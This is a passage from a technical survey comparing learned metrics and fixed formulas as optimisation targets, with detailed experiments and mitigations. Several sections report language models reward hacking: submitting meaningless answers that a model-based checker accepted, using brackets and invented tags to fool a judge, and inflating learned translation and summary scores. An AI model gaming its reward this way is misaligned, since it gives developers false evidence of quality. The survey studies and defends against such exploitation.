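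The right choice also depends on what the developer wants to measure. Viewers comparing two versions may prefer the brighter one even if the director intended a dark scene, so Siniukov and colleagues recommend measuring similarity to the original alongside viewers' preferences. *vmaf neg*, a guide from the video software company Fora Soft, suggests using ordinary VMAF to predict how good a delivered video will look and NEG to compare encoders. Ordinary VMAF can still overrate an over-sharpened video when used for such predictions.

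Image generators have no equivalent of NEG's limit. VMAF can detect that an edit exceeds the original's contrast because it compares the video with the original, but a preference model has no original for judging how saturated a generated image should be.

Netflix released a new version, VMAF v1, in June 2026. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1* that the previous version could be too insensitive to distracting faults such as blockiness, so they added a feature that measures impairments absent from the original video. The NEG limits are now on by default, partly to preserve creative intent, according to thenote.app's summary of *VMAF v1*. The new feature might also penalise the lines and checkerboards that appeared when Fingscheidt and colleagues trained codecs on the earlier version.

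## Learned critics compared with fixed formulas

Image preference models overrate saturated pictures, and VMAF's hand-designed features overrate sharpened video, so optimisation can exploit both learned metrics and fixed rules. The choice between them depends on how well each matches human judgement on ordinary outputs, how much real improvement light optimisation brings, and how each behaves under heavy optimisation. Learned metrics usually match human judgement better, and light optimisation on them has often brought more improvement. Under heavy optimisation, the most reliable targets so far are rules that check an answer exactly, as in mathematics problems, but where no exact check exists, both learned metrics and fixed rules have failed badly.

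### The case for each

The case for using a learned metric as a target rests on three premises:

- Good outputs can differ widely in wording, so a target should give credit for paraphrase.
- A metric trained on human ratings can give this credit, while a count of shared words can't.
- When developers find a fault that the metric overrates, they can add examples of it and retrain.

A learned metric's scores are unchecked on outputs unlike those people rated, and optimising a generator with the metric's gradient can lead it to outputs the metric overrates. Retraining the metric only partly fixes this. Synthetic examples taught MetricX-24 to penalise empty and unrelated translations, but not to penalise missing final punctuation.

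One argument for a fixed formula such as BLEU is that its highest-scoring output is a good one. With a single reference, a text reaches the maximum BLEU of 1 only if it is exactly as long as the reference and all its sequences of up to four words match, which in practice means copying the reference. BLEURT offers no such guarantee. It gave a garbled hotel review 0.90 when the reference was a single letter. A formula is also short enough to read, so developers can look for loopholes in advance, as BLEU's designers did with repeated words and very short outputs.

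A fixed formula deducts points for every difference from the reference, even when the output is better, so the reference limits how much a model can learn from the formula. A formula can also give the right output the top score and a terrible one almost the same score. Terrible outputs that score this high are difficult to produce with BLEU, but turned out to be easy to produce with the speech formula PESQ.

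### Agreement with people on ordinary outputs

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models to predict which summary people would choose. They tested the models on pairs of summaries written by a single 6.7-billion-parameter language model. A reward model of the same size agreed with a human labeller on 69.7% of pairs, close to the 70.8% agreement between two labellers. ROUGE agreed with a labeller on 56.9% of pairs, the same rate as a rule based on length alone.

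ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on summaries from a better model trained with human feedback, while the reward models' agreement was still 62%. ROUGE compares each summary with the one the Reddit poster wrote, and labellers gave those references full marks only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. Once a model writes better summaries than the references, similarity to a reference may no longer be a sign of quality.

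Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *BLEUBERI* how much a formula gains from better references. They had several language models write reference answers to 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two chatbot answers. BLEU can use several references at once.

| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
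| BLEU, one reference by a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU was given a strong model's answer as a reference, while the reward models were given only the prompt and the two answers, so much of BLEU's success comes from the models that wrote the references rather than from its formula. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that they make different errors. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where people can write the same answer in many ways.

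For mathematics, developers usually replace BLEU with a checker that decides whether a model's final answer equals the known one. A rule-based checker uses handwritten rules of equivalence, and a model-based checker uses a language model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets of problems. A rule may not recognise, for example, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equal. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

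Model-based checkers can be better than rule-based ones at judging answers that are equations, matrices or other complex expressions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about such answers. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94% of them. The sample leaves out cases where both made the same mistake, and nobody had trained a model to produce answers that o3 would wrongly accept.

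### When the reference is wrong

Formulas such as BLEU depend entirely on a human reference translation, which may contain errors. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT's expert ratings of references and competing systems from 2022 to 2024. In 2024, no reference ranked first in any of the three language pairs. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair and year.

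The researchers then corrupted references in seven ways and scored each translation against both the clean and the corrupted version. A metric fails on a segment if the translation scores higher against the corrupted reference. The table covers the two corruptions that caused the most trouble, which were replacing names with other names and using references in the wrong language. The last two columns show how many of 36 pairs of translation systems changed order, given as a range across three target languages.

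| Metric | Failures, swapped names | Failures, wrong language | Pairs reordered, swapped names | Pairs reordered, wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 0% | 6–8 | 0–1 |
| BERTScore | 95% | 0% | 5–7 | 0–1 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 27% | 12% | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| MetricX-24 | 23% | 14% | 1–3 | 3–4 |

Swapped names harmed chrF and BERTScore most, while references in the wrong language did more harm to xCOMET and MetricX. BERTScore behaved like chrF despite using a neural network, probably because it also matches the output to the reference piece by piece. xCOMET and MetricX also use the source text, which contains the correct name. They probably tolerate other languages because their multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation similarly. Quality estimators showed the same weakness when they rewarded translations into the wrong language.

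The chrF result calls for caution. Scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 when the names changed, far more than a few new names should cause. The swap was meant to change only the names, but in the paper's one example from the benchmark data, the corrupted reference also rewords the rest of the sentence. Scores may have risen because the new wording was closer to the translations.

A test with naturally occurring errors avoids this problem. For English into German, WMT had two human translations of each text, so Kim and colleagues scored one using the other as the reference. They kept only segments in which the scored translation was free of errors. chrF's correlation with human ratings was 0.14 when the reference was also free of errors and −0.16 when it had errors. MetricX-24's correlation barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. The test covers only one language pair, but it also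 suggests that chrF is more sensitive than MetricX-24 to a faulty reference. Neither test involved optimisation, but a developer who trained a translation system to maximise chrF against faulty references would reward it for reproducing their errors.

### Gains under light optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-$n$ selection to compare ROUGE with three learned reward models as optimisation targets. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from one model, kept the one that the metric scored highest, and asked labellers to compare it with the reference summary. The comparison is fair because selection uses only the order of the scores, so the metrics' different scales don't matter. Selecting by ROUGE peaked after fewer samples, and its best result was substantially worse than any reward model's.

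Translation gave a less clear answer. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained translators into English on either BLEURT or a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences. For each source sentence, the translator generated ten candidates, and the training loss compared the best with the worst:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\left(0,\;\alpha\,(R_{+}-R_{-})-(s_{+}-s_{-})\right)$$

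$R_{+}$ and $R_{-}$ are the highest and lowest candidate rewards, $s_{+}$ and $s_{-}$ are the translator's scores for those two candidates, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The loss reaches zero once the translator scores the higher-reward candidate above the other by a margin proportional to the difference in reward.

| Source language | BLEU: before | After BLEU training | After BLEURT training | BLEURT: before | After BLEU training | After BLEURT training |
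|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.2 | 31.0 | 28.9 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.1 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.2 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Training a translator on BLEU raised its BLEU score by less than one point. Shu and colleagues point out that BLEU gives the same score to candidates that differ only in words missing from the reference, which meant that many sets of candidates gave the translator no training signal. BLEURT distinguishes between such candidates, and training on it raised BLEURT scores by between 11% and 80%.

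Crowdworkers then compared the translations from German, Russian and Japanese, mainly by checking them against the reference. The table shows how often the majority judged the first translator better or worse than the second; the remaining cases were ties.

| Comparison | Accurate meaning | Fluency | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained and original | 24% better, 22% worse | 21% better, 21% worse | 23% better, 17% worse |
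| BLEU-trained and original | 26% better, 16% worse | 21% better, 17% worse | 22% better, 16% worse |
| BLEURT-trained and BLEU-trained | 27% better, 23% worse | 23% better, 23% worse | 25% better, 22% worse |

Shu and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that BLEURT training made translations more accurate and complete. BLEU training had a larger lead over the original translator in accuracy than BLEURT training did, and each row of figures rests on at most 150 comparisons, so even a gap of 26% to 16% could be due to chance. The evaluation does show that BLEURT training caused no obvious harm, even though BLEU fell by 8 points for Japanese. Yan and colleagues also found that BLEURT training did little damage to translations into English, but translations into German and Chinese collapsed.

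A formula with good references can come close to a reward model even in training. Chang and colleagues trained three language models with GRPO, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. From 50,000 prompts, they used the 5,000 on which the untrained models had the lowest BLEU. Some references came from people and the rest from language models. The table gives average scores on four chatbot benchmarks, and the last column shows the scores after training the model to imitate the references directly.

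| Model | Before | BLEU reward | Reward model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 |

Random rewards left the larger Qwen model almost unchanged and made the smaller one worse, so the gains did come from the rewards. The BLEU-trained model's answers also scored higher on an automatic fact-checking metric than those of the model trained with the reward model on two of three question sets, and about the same on the third. BERTScore worked about as well as BLEU as a reward.

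GPT-4.1 mini, itself a learned metric, graded the benchmarks, and the human evaluation was small. Two of the paper's co-authors, who hadn't set up the test, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator may have preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model more often. Training lasted only about 1,250 updates, so the results don't show how well BLEU would work as a reward under more optimisation.

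Learned metrics don't always help, even under light optimisation. Kovacs and colleagues found that choosing translations by MetricX alone brought no gain that human raters could see.

### Heavy optimisation without an exact check

When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser against an earlier reward model, light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as the reward model scored them higher. Eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Optimising too far against ROUGE also made summaries worse.

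Tests on deliberately poor summaries exposed some of the reward models' errors. One test added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that hadn't asked for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 25%. But the larger model did worse when a post's title appeared twice instead of once, scoring the repeated version higher in about 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

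Formulas can fail just as badly. PESQ compares a processed speech recording with a clean one and predicts how listeners would rate its quality. It became an international standard in 2001, and speech-denoising researchers still use it widely, although a newer measure, POLQA, has replaced it. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained the same neural network either to reduce squared error or to raise PESQ. PESQ has no usable gradient, so they used a close approximation that has one. Lacking a gradient therefore gives a formula no lasting protection from being optimised against.

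| Recording | PESQ | POLQA |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 |

A PESQ of 3.82 would have been the best published result on this test set. But the recordings that achieved it contained high-pitched artefacts, and ten audio experts rated them worse than the noisy originals. Of the processed recordings, the experts gave the highest ratings to those from the network trained on squared error, another fixed formula.

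The researchers trained another network to raise PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible, and it put a loud click at the start of each recording. They also got a PESQ of 3.46 without a network, by setting the first sample of each noisy recording to 666 and leaving the rest unchanged. That score would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

The cause lies in PESQ's code, which first brings both recordings to the same volume, estimated from the sum of the squared samples. A single huge sample, such as the click, dominates that sum, so PESQ misjudges the volume of the rest and underestimates the noise. PESQ doesn't penalise the click itself because the next step multiplies the first sample, which contains the click, by zero. Replacing the sum with a measure that ignores extreme samples made the approximation of PESQ almost immune to the click, and its scores still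 correlated at 0.973 with those of ordinary PESQ.

A single faulty step would be much harder to find and correct in a neural network. But PESQ's formula had been public for more than 20 years before an optimiser revealed this flaw. The repair also didn't remove the loophole behind the high-pitched artefacts.

PESQ was exploited even though its reference was a clean recording, so a good reference isn't enough to protect a formula. BLEU may be safer because a text has to share exact word sequences with its reference to score well. But BLEU's record is good partly because training on it has so little effect. In Yan and colleagues' English-to-German experiment, training on BLEU never raised the BLEU score, so it had little chance to cause damage.

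### Heavy optimisation with checkable answers

Rule-based checkers have withstood much longer training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model on mathematics, programming and logic. Rules compared the final answer with the known one, and test cases checked the programs. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps.

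The developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had observed that such models are prone to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the models would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. They did use reward models for general requests, where they had no reliable rule, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. They warn that more steps could have led to exploitation.

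Rule-based checkers succeed partly because of the kinds of errors they make. Suppose a model gives four answers to a problem: two correct, one of them in a form that the rule doesn't recognise, and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so GRPO assigns advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training discourages one correct answer, but the answer it encourages is also correct, and the model can learn to use the accepted form. If a model-based checker accepts a meaningless answer, training encourages that answer. The same meaningless answer may work on every problem, which makes it much easier to learn than mathematics.

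Huang and colleagues observed both effects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a rule-based checker, either alone or with a small language model that rechecked every answer the rule rejected. The rule alone raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0, and adding the language model raised it to 57.3. On general science questions, where the rule recognised only 47% of correct answers, the combination scored 3.6 points higher than the rule alone.

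After being fine-tuned to check answers more accurately, the small language model recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected in ordinary tests, up from 49%, and accepted fewer wrong ones. But when this checker was used to reward another model during training, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell. The model being trained had started to submit answers with no mathematical content, and the checker accepted them. Before this happened, the trained model's best benchmark score was 55.6, barely above the score from training with the rule alone.

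The original version of the small checker had shown no such problem in training, although it accepted many meaningless answers when the researchers tested it directly. They suspect that the model they trained wasn't strong enough to find this weakness, so a checker that works in training with one model may still fail with a stronger one.

Checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were generally easier to fool than xVerify, which gives only a verdict. With xVerify as the second checker, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout. Larger checkers were usually harder to fool, but a mathematics-specialised model with 72 billion parameters accepted 12.0% of the meaningless answers, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

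A strong model-based checker can be a better target than fixed rules when the rules can't handle the answers. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best results on equations and matrices by training with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open language model, as the checker. In further experiments, a judge trained on outputs from the model it would later score worked better than a rule-based checker, a conventional reward model or a judge trained on other models' outputs. Retraining can therefore make a learned metric a better target, as its supporters argue. However, o3 graded their benchmark answers, so the results share the limits of a learned metric.

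### When each kind is safer

The table compares the main types of target on the three properties.

| Target | Agreement on ordinary outputs | Light optimisation | Heavy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU or ROUGE with ordinary references | Weak, and worse on better outputs | Small gains that peak early | ROUGE over-optimised; BLEU sometimes taught nothing |
| BLEU with strong references | Close to reward models on chat, poor on mathematics | Close to a reward model | Not tested |
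| PESQ | Widely used, though superseded | Not tested against listeners | High scores for recordings worse than the noisy originals |
| Reward models and learned translation metrics | Usually the best | Often larger gains, sometimes none | Scores rose as quality fell |
| Rule-based answer checker | Accepts almost no wrong answers but rejects some correct ones | Reliable gains | Held up over 10,400 steps |
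| Model-based answer checker | Best on complex answers | Helped as a second check on rejected answers | Depended on the checker's design and training |

A fixed formula is a safer target than a learned critic when a task has a definite answer and the formula almost never accepts a wrong one. Rejecting some correct answers slows learning but does less harm than accepting wrong ones, especially in long training runs. For open-ended text, a formula such as BLEU is a reasonable choice if its references are better than what the model already writes. Once the model writes better than the references, the formula starts to penalise improvements.

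A learned metric is safer when many different outputs are equally good, the references are poor or missing, and the developer applies only light optimisation. It is better suited to selecting from a fixed generator's samples than to long training, because a fixed generator can't adapt to the metric's errors. The developer also needs a way to notice when the score no longer reflects quality, and new ratings with which to retrain the metric.

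A fixed rule that is precise but too strict works well with a learned checker. The rule can accept the answers that match it, leaving the checker to judge only the ones it rejects, but the checker must still be robust to whatever answers the model learns to submit.

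## Detecting and limiting metric exploitation

Once a developer has optimised for a metric, a higher score on it is no longer good evidence of better outputs. The developer needs an independent check, and can also make exploitation less likely by combining several metrics, optimising less or retraining the metric during optimisation. All of these have helped in experiments, but most fail when the check or the added metric shares the original metric's errors.

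### Held-out metrics

The easiest check is to score the outputs with a metric that played no part in building the system. Pombal and colleagues examined how reliable this is for translation. They distinguished direct metric interference, where a metric is used to choose among finished outputs, from indirect interference, where it affects the translation model's parameters through the training data or objective.

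Filtering training data with a quality estimator was a case of indirect interference. Across three filters and nine metrics, models trained on filtered data beat a model trained on randomly chosen data on 25 of 27 scores, which leaves little doubt that filtering helped.

MBR decoding, their case of direct interference, gave less consistent results. They sampled 20 English-to-Chinese translations of each source from a 7-billion-parameter model and used a metric to select one. Lower MetricX scores are better.

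| Selection | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

A developer who selected with COMET and checked with CometKiwi or MetricX would have concluded that the translations improved, but BLEU and chrF indicated that they got worse. In the other three translation directions, the learned metrics all agreed.

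Pombal and colleagues looked at individual segments to see where the conflict came from. They compared two models of different sizes, neither of which used a metric to choose its output, and found that COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When they compared COMET-based MBR with greedy decoding from the same model, the share fell to about 63%, and on roughly a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET was still almost 2 points higher on average. Between ordinary systems, a gap of that size would mean people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

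Selecting with BLEURT raised COMET relative to chrF in the same way, though less strongly, so COMET is a poor check on a system tuned with BLEURT even though the two metrics are different. COMET scores were also inflated relative to human ratings when the team repeated the comparison on WMT's 2024 data. The conflict with chrF alone doesn't prove that COMET was wrong, since chrF penalises good paraphrases.

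*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for English into German. Selecting translations with COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points, CometKiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5, while BLEU fell by 0.5. The metrics use different scales, but those with less in common with COMET generally gained less.

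### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which replaces the compromised score with a prediction based on other metrics:

1. Take translations from a system that nobody tuned to COMET, and score them with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the other four scores.
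3. Score the COMET-tuned system's translations with those four metrics, and use the forest's prediction in place of the real COMET score.

Suppose a translation's COMET score is 89, but its other four scores normally accompany a COMET of 86. MintAdjust reports 86.

The test used Tower-70B, the COMET-reranked system that automatic metrics had overrated at WMT 2024. The table shows agreement with the human ranking, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, for pairs of systems that include Tower. The strong opponents in these pairs were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

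| Metric | All opponents | Strong opponents |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust improves on plain COMET by 0.0001 against all opponents and 0.007 against strong ones, which is too little to support the paper's claim that it ranks systems more accurately. One variant reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 tried on the same test data, so part of its lead may be luck. The correction also misses faults that all four of the other metrics overrate, because the forest then predicts a high COMET score for them.

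In the table, replacing COMET with another learned metric didn't help. All of these metrics were trained on similar human ratings, and most use related language models. A check should therefore differ from the target metric in both its training data and its underlying model.

Research on reward models supports both parts of this rule. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models using the same human preferences. When one reward model chose the best of several answers, reward models built on the same copy of T5 scored its choices higher than reward models built on other copies did. Training data also mattered, as a larger T5 evaluator trained on the same preferences detected less exploitation than PaLM 2, a general language model not trained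 on them.

A good check has to be accurate as well as independent. chrF has the least in common with COMET, but it was by far the worst at ranking Tower against its competitors. For translation, the accurate automatic metrics are mostly related to each other.

### Ensembles of critics

Instead of keeping a second metric for checking, a developer can optimise several at once, so that an output has to score well on all or most of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

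$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalised}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

Suppose one reward model scores a bad answer 4 and four others score it 1, while all five score a decent answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1.6 to 1.5. It scores 1 under the worst-case rule and 0.88 under the penalised rule with $\lambda=0.5$, so both rules select the decent answer. If all five models scored the bad answer 4, every rule would select it.

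Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people and reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They then used an ensemble of five small reward models to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. The final gold score was about 75% higher than with a single reward model, and about 30% higher when no labels were reversed. The gold score never declined when they used the lowest of the five models' scores or penalised disagreement between the models, but it did decline when they averaged the scores and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

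Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead and got smaller gains. For summaries of Reddit posts, the output chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time, according to the larger T5 evaluator. An ensemble whose members shared the same copy of T5 raised this to 87.3%, and one built on five different copies raised it to 90%. The worst-case rule was generally no better than the mean.

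Some faults survived even with the more varied ensemble because every member rewarded them. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the post being summarised. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which removes the risk of getting them wrong.

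Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind this. If $J$ judges make errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\text{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\,\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the judges' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho=0.5$, averaging five judges reduces the variance to $0.6\sigma^2$, and no number of judges can bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$. $J$ correlated judges are equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so these five are equivalent to about 1.7.

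We can't detect the error that all the judges share from their scores alone. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Disagreement between judges points to errors that averaging already reduces, and judges who all approve an answer may still share a serious error.

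Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, using 32 answers per problem from a weak model. Selecting answers by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer available. Across all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, and no other rule, including the worst-case rule, did clearly better than the mean.

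Choosing judge models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best model alone and about 94% predicted for nine independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. They were also equivalent to about two independent judges when they compared pairs of chatbot answers. A panel still has some value, because a developer without the correct answers doesn't know which judge is best.

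The same limit probably applies to a remedy that Soetedjo and colleagues propose for MBR decoding. They arrange the scores of every candidate against every stand-in reference in a matrix, keep its few strongest patterns and discard the rest as noise. They report better scores on the metrics not used for selection. But if a metric overrates candidate $i$ by $b_i$ against every reference, it adds $b_i$ to every score in row $i$. The method keeps regular patterns like this, so it should remove erratic errors better than consistent ones. Kovacs and colleagues' rank averaging, which human raters preferred to greedy decoding, likewise protects mainly against errors that the metrics don't share.

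### Stopping early

Early stopping uses the part of training in which score and quality rise together, but the developer has to know when that part ends. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking*, the study by Khalaf and colleagues, offers a way to find this point for best-of-$n$ selection. Let $u$ be the share of a model's ordinary outputs that score below a given output, and $q(u)$ the average true quality at that level. The best of $n$ samples has a value of $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so its expected quality is

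$$f(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

In an invented example, $q(u)=u-u^{20}$, so quality rises with the score over most of the range and falls sharply near the top. Expected quality with $n$ samples is then $f(n)=n/(n+1)-n/(n+20)$, which is 0.45 for one sample, peaks at 0.63 for four or five, and drops to 0.16 for 100.

The developer needs true ratings for a sample of outputs, but only once. However, results for large $n$ depend on the highest-scoring outputs, few of which have ratings. With 100 candidates, 63% of winners come from the top 1% of outputs, and a set of 500 rated outputs contains only five from that top 1%.

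*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped reinforcement learning when an automatic detector signalled exploitation. GPT-4 judged the results better than those from training with a KL penalty, which restricts the model even while the reward is still accurate.

### KL and gradient penalties

The downside of a KL penalty depends on how easily the reward can be exploited. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, using either a rule-based checker or a small language model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

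| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. With the judge, it kept the larger model from collapsing, but accuracy stayed well below the level reached with the rule and no penalty. Coste and colleagues likewise found that preventing over-optimisation took a KL penalty 20 times as strong with a single reward model as with an ensemble, and that this clearly reduced final quality.

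The last column penalises steep changes in the average reward $J(\phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. Training maximises

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often depend on some fragile detail, such as the extra brackets and invented tags that fooled their judge. A small change to the model then changes the reward sharply. The penalty steers training towards regions where similar models earn similar rewards. It also suggests a warning sign, because the size of the gradient increased when exploitation began.

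The researchers acknowledge that the method could fail if a metric scores a broad class of outputs too highly. For example, a preference model that gives all saturated pictures high scores might have no steep peak for the penalty to avoid.

### Smaller candidate pools

Reranking fewer candidates also limits optimisation pressure, but it can remove the real improvement first. In *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023), MBR decoding with five candidates did worse than the same translator without MBR. The COMET score levelled off at about 50 candidates, so a pool of around that size would have captured most of the gain in that experiment.

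In MBR decoding, the candidates also serve as references, but reducing the number of each has different effects. Soetedjo and colleagues kept 256 candidates and cut the references from 256 to four. Selecting with COMET then raised COMET by 7.2 points rather than 8.0, but the loss in BLEU grew from 0.5 to 1.3. With so few references, one unusual reference can determine which candidate is selected, while choosing among 256 candidates still favours those whose COMET scores are too high. To reduce optimisation pressure, it is better to use fewer candidates and keep enough references for a stable average.

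Another option is to keep the pool but choose less strictly. Soft best-of-$n$ picks candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

so a larger $\lambda$ favours the highest score more strongly. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this for robot control with 75 candidate actions. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of the safety rules.

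### Retraining the critic

All of these limits leave the metric's errors in place. Retraining the metric on the optimiser's latest outputs can correct the errors currently in use, and GANs do this continuously. If an image $x$ has probability density $p_r(x)$ among real images and $p_g(x)$ among generated ones, the discriminator's output $D(x)$ should maximise

$$p_r(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log\left(1-D(x)\right)$$

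Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D(x)=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_g(x)}$$

If the generator produces a pattern too often, $p_g$ rises for images with that pattern and the discriminator's score for them falls, so the generator no longer benefits from producing it.

When a discriminator is updated alongside the generator, its score no longer measures progress. The best discriminator gives every image 0.5 when the generator is perfect, but so does a discriminator that has learned nothing. This is one reason to evaluate GANs with a frozen metric such as FID. A discriminator also penalises every difference from the real data, including differences that people would like.

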